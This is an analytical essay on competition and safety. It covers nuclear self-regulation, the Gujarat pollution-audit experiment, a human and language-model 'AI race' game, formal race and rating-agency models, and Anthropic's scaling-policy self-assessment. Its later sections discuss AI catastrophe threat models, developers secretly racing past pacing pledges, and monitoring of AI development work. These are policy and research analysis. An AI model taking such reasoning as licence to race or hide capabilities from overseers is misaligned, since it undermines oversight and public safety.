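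Rees thinks INPO greatly improved the industry's safety. His evidence is a detailed history, and he could not compare members with non-members because every operator belonged. The NRC also tightened its own oversight after Three Mile Island, which may explain some of the improvement. The contrast with Responsible Care is only suggestive, because nobody has measured the two programmes in the same way.

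Even so, INPO had several advantages that the chemical programme lacked. A bad grade counted against a utility's executives in front of their peers, and it could also cost the utility money, because the utilities' mutual insurer considered INPO's grades when setting premiums. Operators also had a stake in each other's plants through liability insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, they had to contribute if an accident at another plant cost more than that plant's own insurance could pay. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) studied the Act at a time when it required about $660 million of cover.

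INPO could also rely on a regulator with the power to close a plant. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the utility changed little. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility a scathing assessment, which had far more effect than its earlier warnings, and the utility's top executives left.

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), King similarly concludes that effective programmes in other industries discipline members through pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of government regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

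In both industries, an accident at one firm hurt the others, so that alone cannot explain why INPO seems to have done better. But the damage was more immediate in nuclear power, where one more meltdown could have led the government to close reactors across the country, whereas people who disliked chemical companies still bought their products. The nuclear industry also had fewer firms to watch, and none could avoid inspection by staying out of INPO.

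INPO's founders also had the advantage that most utilities served separate territories in 1979, so a company that admitted an embarrassing fault did not lose customers to a competitor. This makes INPO a weaker precedent for close rivals policing each other. When utilities later sold half the reactors into competitive markets, the new owners had more reason to keep useful knowledge to themselves. Hausman found no sign that safety suffered, but she did not study whether the owners became less open with each other.

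## Experiments on auditors and on racing

The market data leave some doubt about cause. Experimenters can avoid this by randomly assigning people to different rules, as economists have done with real pollution auditors in India. Two other researchers set up a small technology race for paid volunteers, but every volunteer had a rival, so there was no group without competition for comparison.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

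Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a pollution audit every year. An audit firm visits three times, measures the factory's air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the firm. The rules are strict on paper. Audit teams need recertification every two years, no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and a firm that files a false report can lose its licence.

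Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the numbers. Unlike New York's garages, Gujarat's auditors could undercut one another on price, and skipping the work let them charge less.

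The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They picked about half at random and changed the rules for those plants in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
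- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of these plants without warning the auditors.

At the plants under the old rules, 73% of the auditors' readings for particulates (soot and dust from the boiler chimney) fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. If the bunching had come from factories aiming to stay just within the limit, rather than from auditors falsifying readings, the repeat readings would have bunched there too. The colleges found 59% of readings over the limit, while the auditors reported 7%.

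Across all pollutants, about 56% of the repeat readings at these plants met the limit, but about 85% of the auditors' readings did. The new rules cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5, reducing false passes by 81%. Under the new rules, auditors still put 39% of their particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules. The reform therefore did more than attract honest auditors, because the same firms reported differently depending on who chose, paid and checked them.

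### Cleaner factories, with some doubt

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower where the new rules had applied. The fall was almost entirely in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened to close a plant, or cut off its electricity, in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. An honest audit was therefore much riskier for a very dirty plant than for one slightly over the limit.

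The evidence on emissions is weaker than the evidence on honesty. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for much of the difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are real, because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

### What can take the credit

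All the treated plants got the new rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The bonus for accuracy started a year after the rest, which gives Duflo and colleagues some weaker evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. The bonus is a likely cause, provided nothing else changed for the treated plants then.

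There is also tentative evidence that the repeat readings mattered. Auditors whose work had recently been checked became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised they might be checked there too. Higher income alone probably does not explain the improvement, since audit firms working under both sets of rules had the extra money whichever plants they were auditing.

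The parts probably also depend on each other. A factory can bribe an auditor it did not choose if nobody repeats the readings. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors known to be lenient will keep getting work despite occasional checks. Even an honest auditor can't cover the cost of the measurements with a fee of 24,000 rupees.

Random assignment ended the competition for clients, but an auditor without competitors might also sell a pass if the factory were paying and nobody checked. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' verdicts depend on their incentives, but weaker evidence about how much of the dishonesty came from competition. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in a market with few firms have more reason to protect their reputations, which fits what happened to credit ratings as Fitch grew. They add that recent American experience shows having few firms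 is not enough without oversight.

They tentatively estimate that the reform cost roughly $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people repeating the auditors' readings might have started to collude with the auditors.

### A technology race for volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied the producers' side of the problem. They recruited participants through the research recruitment website Prolific and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant received £2 and could earn up to £5 more in about 20 minutes.

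Each volunteer ran an imaginary company racing against another volunteer's. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. They also earned a few points:

- If both chose Safe, each got 1 point.
- If both chose Unsafe, each got 2 points.
- If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

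The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth there was a 20% chance of it ending after each round. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Under the 60% maximum, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. The loser faced no risk, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

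Here are three rounds between two invented players, Asha and Ben.

| Round | Asha's choice | Ben's choice | Asha's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 1 step, 0.6 points | 1.5 steps, 2.4 points |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.5 steps, 2.6 points | 3 steps, 4.4 points |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 4 steps, 5 points | 4 steps, 5 points |

Asha starts carefully, sees Ben get ahead and switches to Unsafe. By the end of round 3 she has caught up. A real game could not end this early, but if this one did, with a maximum risk of 60%, Asha and Ben would each get 50 points from the prize, bringing each player's total to 55. Both chose Unsafe in two rounds out of three, so each would have a 40% chance of losing all 55 points. On average, each would end up with 33 points.

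If Asha had chosen Safe every time and Ben's moves had stayed the same, she would have lost the race with 2.2 points. If the maximum risk were raised to 90%, catching up would be worth less, 22 points on average, but still ten times as much as staying safe and losing.

Choosing Unsafe can also earn a player more points against a careful opponent. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and Ben always chooses Safe. Asha gets 59 points if she does the same. If she chooses Unsafe once, she wins outright with 110.4 points but runs a 10% risk of a setback, so she averages about 99. The prize therefore gave players a good reason to choose Unsafe, and those who did were not necessarily panicking about their rivals.

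### What the volunteers did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels, and those who preferred riskier gambles were no more likely to choose it.

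The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people did not play as their model predicted. This group chose Unsafe more often, about 64% of the time. But the researchers ran the groups at different times and recruited different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

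The more interesting results are more likely to be flukes, because they come from exploratory analyses that the researchers chose after seeing their predictions fail. A player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the opponent had just done so. In the most detailed analysis, the coefficient on the opponent's choice was 0.61 for a player who had just chosen Safe, an odds ratio of about 1.8. This would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

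The size of this effect depends on the method. A simpler analysis gives an odds ratio of about 2.3. The preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game, gives about 1.3 and falls just short of statistical significance. The link is probably real, but 1.8 is not a precise estimate. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading the link as cause and effect, because each player's latest move may reflect everything that happened earlier in the race.

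The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the analysis omits the player's first-round choice. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate instead links a bigger lead to slightly more Unsafe choices.

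A larger gap in the experiment is that every participant had an opponent. The researchers varied the risk but not the competition, so they cannot say whether people would have chosen Unsafe less often without an opponent. Their results describe how people behave within a race. Testing whether racing makes people less careful would require a comparison group that isn't racing.

### Language models in the same race

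A month later, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, published *Humans Are More Diverse*, which compared 340 of the human players with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played the same game against a copy of itself.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next Unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | Opponent's last move |
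| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stands out |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Opponent's last move |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but apparently for different reasons. The opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight in the human data and only 7% in the model's data. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people hardly distinguished between maximum risks of 60% and 90%.

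Individual models also played much more uniformly than people. The researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. Human games included all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 game fell into one of two patterns and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into one of three.

In some games, the researchers described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. In the models tested this way, changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's own attitudes to risk had made almost no difference to their choices, so the description seems to have worked more like an order than like a personality.

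It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Volunteers had to pass a comprehension test, which 27 of the 471 recruited failed. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time. But it correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time, so a model like this can make moves that look sensible without following the race.

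Pham and colleagues varied the number of competitors, which the human experiment had not done, by running races of three, four and five players with two of the OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as players were added. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, so the results can't show whether more competition matters, even for these two models.

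### From a short game to a company

The game showed the volunteers their exact risk in every round, so they only had to decide whether to accept it, not judge whether anything was safe. Tarn, the fictional battery maker, has to estimate its risk from fire tests, which it can cut short or explain away. The game has no tests, so it more closely resembles Tarn's decision to lower its standard to match a rival's, knowingly accepting more danger.

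A company also faces pressures that should make it more careful than a volunteer. Its board can ask for reasons, its engineers have months to object, and a lawsuit could cost more than the launch earned. A volunteer who chose Unsafe risked a few pounds and did not have to justify the choice to anyone.

Other differences suggest the opposite. The managers of a company may gain far more than £2 from beating a rival, while much of the harm from a bad product falls on its customers. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so a volunteer who would not gamble with a stranger's safety had no reason to hold back. It is therefore unclear whether companies would be more or less reckless than the volunteers, and the 56% figure should not be applied to them.

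The game is better evidence that people can match a rival's risk-taking even with no boss, no investors and no special liking for risk. Players tended to follow an opponent's Unsafe move with one of their own. If firms do the same, replacing reckless managers with cautious ones may not help much. The game is also an inexpensive way to test remedies, and Fernández Domingos and Han suggest trying transparency, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns. It would be just as useful to give some players no rival, or to hide the true risk and make players pay for tests to discover it.

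The Gujarat experiment deserves more weight as evidence about real businesses, because its auditors had fees and licences to lose and knew their clients could go elsewhere. But false passes were also unusually easy to catch there, because an engineering college could visit the same chimney ten days later and take another reading. Nobody can check that quickly whether Tarn's batteries will be safe for ten years, as the company claims.

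## Formal models of racing and of lenient certifiers

Economists and AI researchers study the same problem with mathematical models whose rules closely resemble those of the race experiment. Some of these models cover developers racing for a prize, and others cover certifiers who sell their verdicts.

### A leader that cuts safety to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a team can make up for lower capability by lowering s. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and cutting safety gains a team little.

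A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

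With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With enmity of 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The rival would then have to cut its safety to 0.3 to win, and winning would be worth 0.3 to it. Losing is also worth 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so the rival gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.8, the rival could win with a level just under 0.5, which would be worth more than the 0.4 it would get from losing.

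The most capable team always wins in this model, so competition does not change the winner. The danger comes entirely from the threat of being overtaken.

### Why knowing rivals' capabilities can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know only their own capability, and when they know nobody's, including their own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

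| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing must choose one safety level for every race it might be in. A small cut in safety wins it a few close races it would otherwise have lost, but adds risk to all the races it would have won anyway. In the first column, the extra wins do not outweigh the added risk, so both teams stay fully safe.

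When teams know everyone's capability, they can see when a race is close, and the leader then has to cut safety to stay ahead. A leader far ahead can be completely safe, but it cannot be safer than that, so lopsided races do not offset the added risk in close ones. When teams know only their own capability, the less capable ones take the risks. If capability matters a great deal, a risky team is then unlikely to win, because it would win only if every other team were also weak.

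The last column shows an exception, where it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own because enmity is low and skill matters little. More teams usually mean more danger, but this can reverse when teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough, because the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI researchers were close to not knowing their own teams' capability, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. That argument is less plausible now that developers publish test results with their models.

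### A rating agency's fee and its reputation

A rating agency can earn a fee whether or not it is first. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models its rating as a choice between a fee now and its reputation later. A company wants to sell an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good investment never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability p. The agency studies the investment and gets a private signal that is right with probability q, between one half and 1. It then proposes a rating, and the company pays a fee F only if it agrees to publish that rating. If an investment that the agency rated good later defaults, the agency loses C through damage to its reputation.

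A company has little reason to pay for a bad rating, so an honest agency earns nothing after a bad signal. A dishonest agency earns F but loses C if there is a default, which has probability q × p after a bad signal. Inflating the rating is therefore profitable if F is greater than q × p × C.

Suppose the signal is right 80% of the time, bad investments default 25% of the time, and a damaged reputation would cost the agency $3 million. The expected cost of inflating a rating is $600,000, so the agency won't do it for a fee of $500,000. In a boom, when bad investments default only 15% of the time, the expected cost falls to $360,000 and the agency inflates the rating. Bolton and colleagues predict more inflation in good times for this reason, and because more investors then take ratings at face value. They also predict that agencies will favour their biggest and most regular customers.

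A second agency lets the company shop around for a good rating, which does harm even if both agencies are honest. With one agency, a bad investment gets a good rating 20% of the time. With two agencies that make independent mistakes, at least one gives it a good rating 36% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). The company publishes the good rating and withholds any bad one. Sophisticated investors may wonder why they see only one rating, but trusting investors do not. Under a wide range of assumptions, Bolton and colleagues find that a single agency serves the market better than two, although two ratings should contain more information.

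Shopping also weakens the reward for a good reputation. An agency that refuses to inflate a rating loses the fee, and because the company hides the low rating, investors never learn that the agency was right.

Bolton and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn's evidence on Fitch to support their model, but that study covered corporate bonds, and issuers could shop for ratings more easily with mortgage-backed securities.

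In the model, making companies pay before they see the rating removes the agency's reason to inflate it. Companies could still hide bad ratings, so Bolton and colleagues would also require them to disclose every rating they order. They warn that an agency paid in advance may do careless work, and suggest that regulators oversee its methods. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013) model this problem in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, where the quality of a rating depends on effort that only the agency can observe. The Gujarat reform dealt with both biased reporting and careless work by paying auditors a fixed fee and repeating some of their measurements.

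### Two firms that can race or pace

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, each team chooses its level of safety once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability, A₁ or A₂, is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold X is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is above X, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which disasters happen, and in the simplest case it does not depend on how far above the threshold the firms are.

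Before a disaster, firm 1 earns profits at the rate exp(αA₁ − βA₂). Its own progress, A₁, raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress, A₂, lowers them at the smaller rate β. Firms discount future profits at a rate r greater than α − β.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed g and face no risk. Their profits grow at g(α − β), so each firm is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) per dollar of current annual profit. If both race at speed 1, profits grow at α − β, but the hazard λ adds to the discount rate r, so each firm is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)) per dollar. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

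With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.10, the cutoff hazard is 0.05 a year. Below that, either firm can do better by racing forever, so the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold. A hazard just under the cutoff still implies about a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. The firms accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

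### Why racing and pacing can both last

A firm that slows down alone loses more profit growth than one that slows down together with its rival. It gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth from its own progress, and the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. If both firms slow, each is also harmed less by the other's progress, so its net loss is only (1 − g)(α − β).

If α = 0.30 and β = 0.20, their difference is still 0.10, and the second cutoff, (1 − g)α, is 0.15. When the hazard is between 5% and 15% a year, racing and pacing are both equilibria, because each firm does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. One way to sustain pacing is for each firm to pace only as long as the other does, and to race forever after any breach.

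Above 15%, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm slightly ahead would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never slowed. Faster safety progress lowers the cutoffs. If g were 0.9 instead of 0.5, they would fall to 1% and 3%, because firms would give up little by keeping to the threshold.

These results depend on where the firms start. If safety is far enough behind, the leader races forever, because it would lose too much by waiting for the threshold to catch up.

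Greater danger makes pacing easier in this model, but Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that it does not deter racing at all. In Tan's model, developers expect a rival to deploy powerful AI soon whatever they do. Each developer then faces the same threat of catastrophe whether it waits or deploys, so only the prize affects its decision. Making the catastrophe worse stops no launches and increases the number that are bad even for the developers themselves. In Tan's view, making developers liable for the harm, or sharing the winner's prize, could change the decision.

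In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down lowers the risk, and its rival may slow down too, but in Tan's model, waiting just gives the rival the prize. Tan's assumption seems more reasonable in the last weeks before a launch than in the preceding years, when companies still have time to respond to each other.

### Hidden capabilities

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm keeps a new AI system hidden for a time L before deploying it. Until deployment, the rival cannot see the system, and it earns no money and creates no risk. A firm that has promised to pace can therefore race secretly for time L and build a lead of L(1 − g). When the rival finds out, it starts racing but cannot close the gap.

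Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails with or without a lag, and at or above the upper cutoff it survives any lag. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 12%, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of about 1.4 years when the hazard is 6% a year and 4.3 years when it is 8%. In this example, a delay of a few months would make pacing fail only if the hazard were barely above 5%.

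The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out any danger from systems a company uses only internally. If such systems are dangerous, a secret race would put the rival and the public at risk before anyone outside knew about it.

### The dispute over transparency between rivals

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that rivals are often safer when they know less about each other, whereas Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from revealing their internal progress. The two models differ in their assumptions about what a firm learns and what it can do afterwards.

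In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the information concerns abilities that the teams cannot change. Each team learns from it how close the race is, then makes a single decision. The teams have no agreement, so there is no breach to detect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms repeatedly choose their speed, which determines their capabilities. A firm that learns its rival has sped up knows that the rival has broken an arrangement, and it can respond. Expecting this response may deter both firms from speeding up.

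The value of transparency therefore depends on whether the companies have an arrangement to protect. If they don't, news that a rival is a month behind mainly gives the leader a reason to hurry. Companies that do have an arrangement need to know whether the others are keeping to it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an outside evaluator with access to internal work. Such an evaluator might be able to report whether a company was keeping to the agreed pace without revealing to its rivals exactly how capable its models were. Armstrong and colleagues similarly acknowledge that secrecy can make trust and agreements harder to build.

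In the model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs slow down if they all publish every capability finding immediately, because no lab can get ahead. Real releases are late and incomplete, and they also help foreign competitors, which the model does not include.

### How much difference a race might make

Gan numerically models a race between three equal labs. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, while finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan compares this race with a rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff.

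| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month removes 33 times as much hazard as the common rule would require. Most of the difference comes from the prize, and the rest comes from each lab ignoring the danger its speed creates for the others. The prize's share of the gap in risk depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it after labs already count all the danger their own research adds closes only 39%.

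One lab's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Racing also offsets some of the benefit of extra safety research. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise capability research to 75%, and the risk would be 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety spending under a common rule. The voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model.

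The figures for the racing labs are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed the 50% research share, and then adjusted the strength of the contest until racing labs would choose that share. The model therefore provides no evidence that labs race this fast. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller gain. If it starts below about 12%, labs don't choose the assumed speed, however strong the contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%, though those estimates do not assume a race at full speed. The contrast between one lab's restraint and a common rule is more informative than any single percentage, but it also comes from a model in which labs choose a research share once and never revise it.

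### When pledges help

In Gan's model, a lab that promised to slow down would gain by breaking its promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies pledges that carry a penalty if broken.

In the model, two developers race for a prize much larger than their other costs and earnings. A safe developer moves at speed 1, and an unsafe one moves at a higher speed s but has a probability R of losing everything. The developers do better if both are safe whenever R is above 1 − 1/s, but safety spreads through imitation of successful developers only when R is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When R is between the two thresholds, developers choose to be unsafe although they would all gain from being safe. The choices of volunteers in the race experiment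 fit these thresholds much less closely.

Han and colleagues then let both developers pledge in advance to be safe. If a developer signs and then cheats, the other developer or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. Developers who refuse to sign escape punishment, but most developers willing to sign will act unsafely when racing against them. In the middle range, such pledges produce more safety than punishment alone. When punishing hurts the punisher too much relative to the harm it does to the cheater, some developers sign and cheat.

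The argument for pledges over blanket penalties is that regulators may not know the risk early on. Where the risk (R) is below 33%, Han and colleagues consider unsafe development better for the group, and blanket penalties would discourage it. But the group includes only developers, and a 30% chance of failure may be worth taking for them even if it is terrible for people who live near the product. The low-risk range is therefore a poor guide to when the public should accept unsafe work.

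A pledge also has to be specific enough for somebody to notice a breach. Almost any test plan would satisfy a promise to "test thoroughly", but a company that promises twelve weeks of fire tests and runs only five has broken its pledge.

### What the racing firms are assumed to know

Most race models assume that a firm knows how much risk it is taking. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that chooses a safety level of 0.6 knows that it has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see the safety threshold and know the hazard above it. Boeing's managers did not know the risk they were taking when they approved a more powerful MCAS without hearing what their own test pilot had found. Volkswagen knew what its cars emitted and deceived regulators about it, but race models rarely include a regulator that firms can deceive.

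A wrong estimate of the hazard can do as much damage as a reckless decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, two firms can keep each other to a safe pace when the hazard is 8% a year. If the true hazard is 8% but both firms believe it is 4%, they will race, and each will think its decision is sensible.

Competition can also make it more likely that somebody acts on a bad estimate. Suppose Tarn, the fictional battery maker, and a rival develop equally dangerous batteries and test them honestly, but each company's tests have a 20% chance of missing the danger. If Tarn were alone, a dangerous battery would reach the shops 20% of the time. With two companies making independent mistakes, at least one dangerous battery would reach the shops 36% of the time, as with the two honest rating agencies. If only one company misses the danger, it launches while the other stays out of the market.

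Bolton and colleagues' model is closer to self-assessment because the agency chooses what to report. A developer that judges its own product faces a similar choice, but its incentive is the profit from a launch rather than a fee. In the model, however, the agency always knows its own signal. It may mislead investors, but it never shortens a test to avoid bad news or persuades itself that a result is better than it is.

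In a model of self-assessment, a firm would have to learn about its risk by testing and lose ground to a rival with each week of testing. Fudenberg and Koh mention an earlier model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) that includes part of this. In that model, developers are in a race, and waiting gives them time to learn more about a risky technology.

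## How AI developers' safety rules treat rivals

In the race models, a firm decides how careful to be based on what it expects its rivals to do. OpenAI and Anthropic have included similar reasoning in their safety frameworks. A rival clause is a passage that lets a developer change its safeguards, or its duty to pause, because of what competitors do. The value of such a clause depends on the rest of the framework, so it helps to follow one self-assessment from beginning to end.

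### One self-assessment from threshold to publication

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four capability thresholds. One concerns AI that automates AI research, which could make models improve so quickly that other dangers arrive before anyone is ready for them.

Anthropic wrote the threshold itself and counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if the computing power and efficiency behind the models normally multiply ninefold in a year, they would have to multiply 81-fold (9 × 9). Progress must also look likely to accelerate further.

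Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July change excludes cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but something else slows it down, so the overall pace stays level. Anthropic's reason, that a level trend may well stay level, is sensible, but the company revised the threshold while getting close to it.

Since October 2024, Anthropic has argued from whatever evidence it has rather than use a fixed test, because it thinks tests chosen in advance can miss new risks or be too cautious. In February 2026, it ruled out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an earlier version of the research threshold, but wrote that this took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

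In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, which was the limit. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted copy of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. The estimate was so close to the limit that either conclusion was defensible, and the decision was Anthropic's.

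On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold after all, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Meeting the threshold does not oblige it to stop. The policy has one list of safeguards that Anthropic plans for itself and a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry. Its own list includes ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble. Under the industry list, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither a state-backed team nor its own chief executive could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry list on its own.

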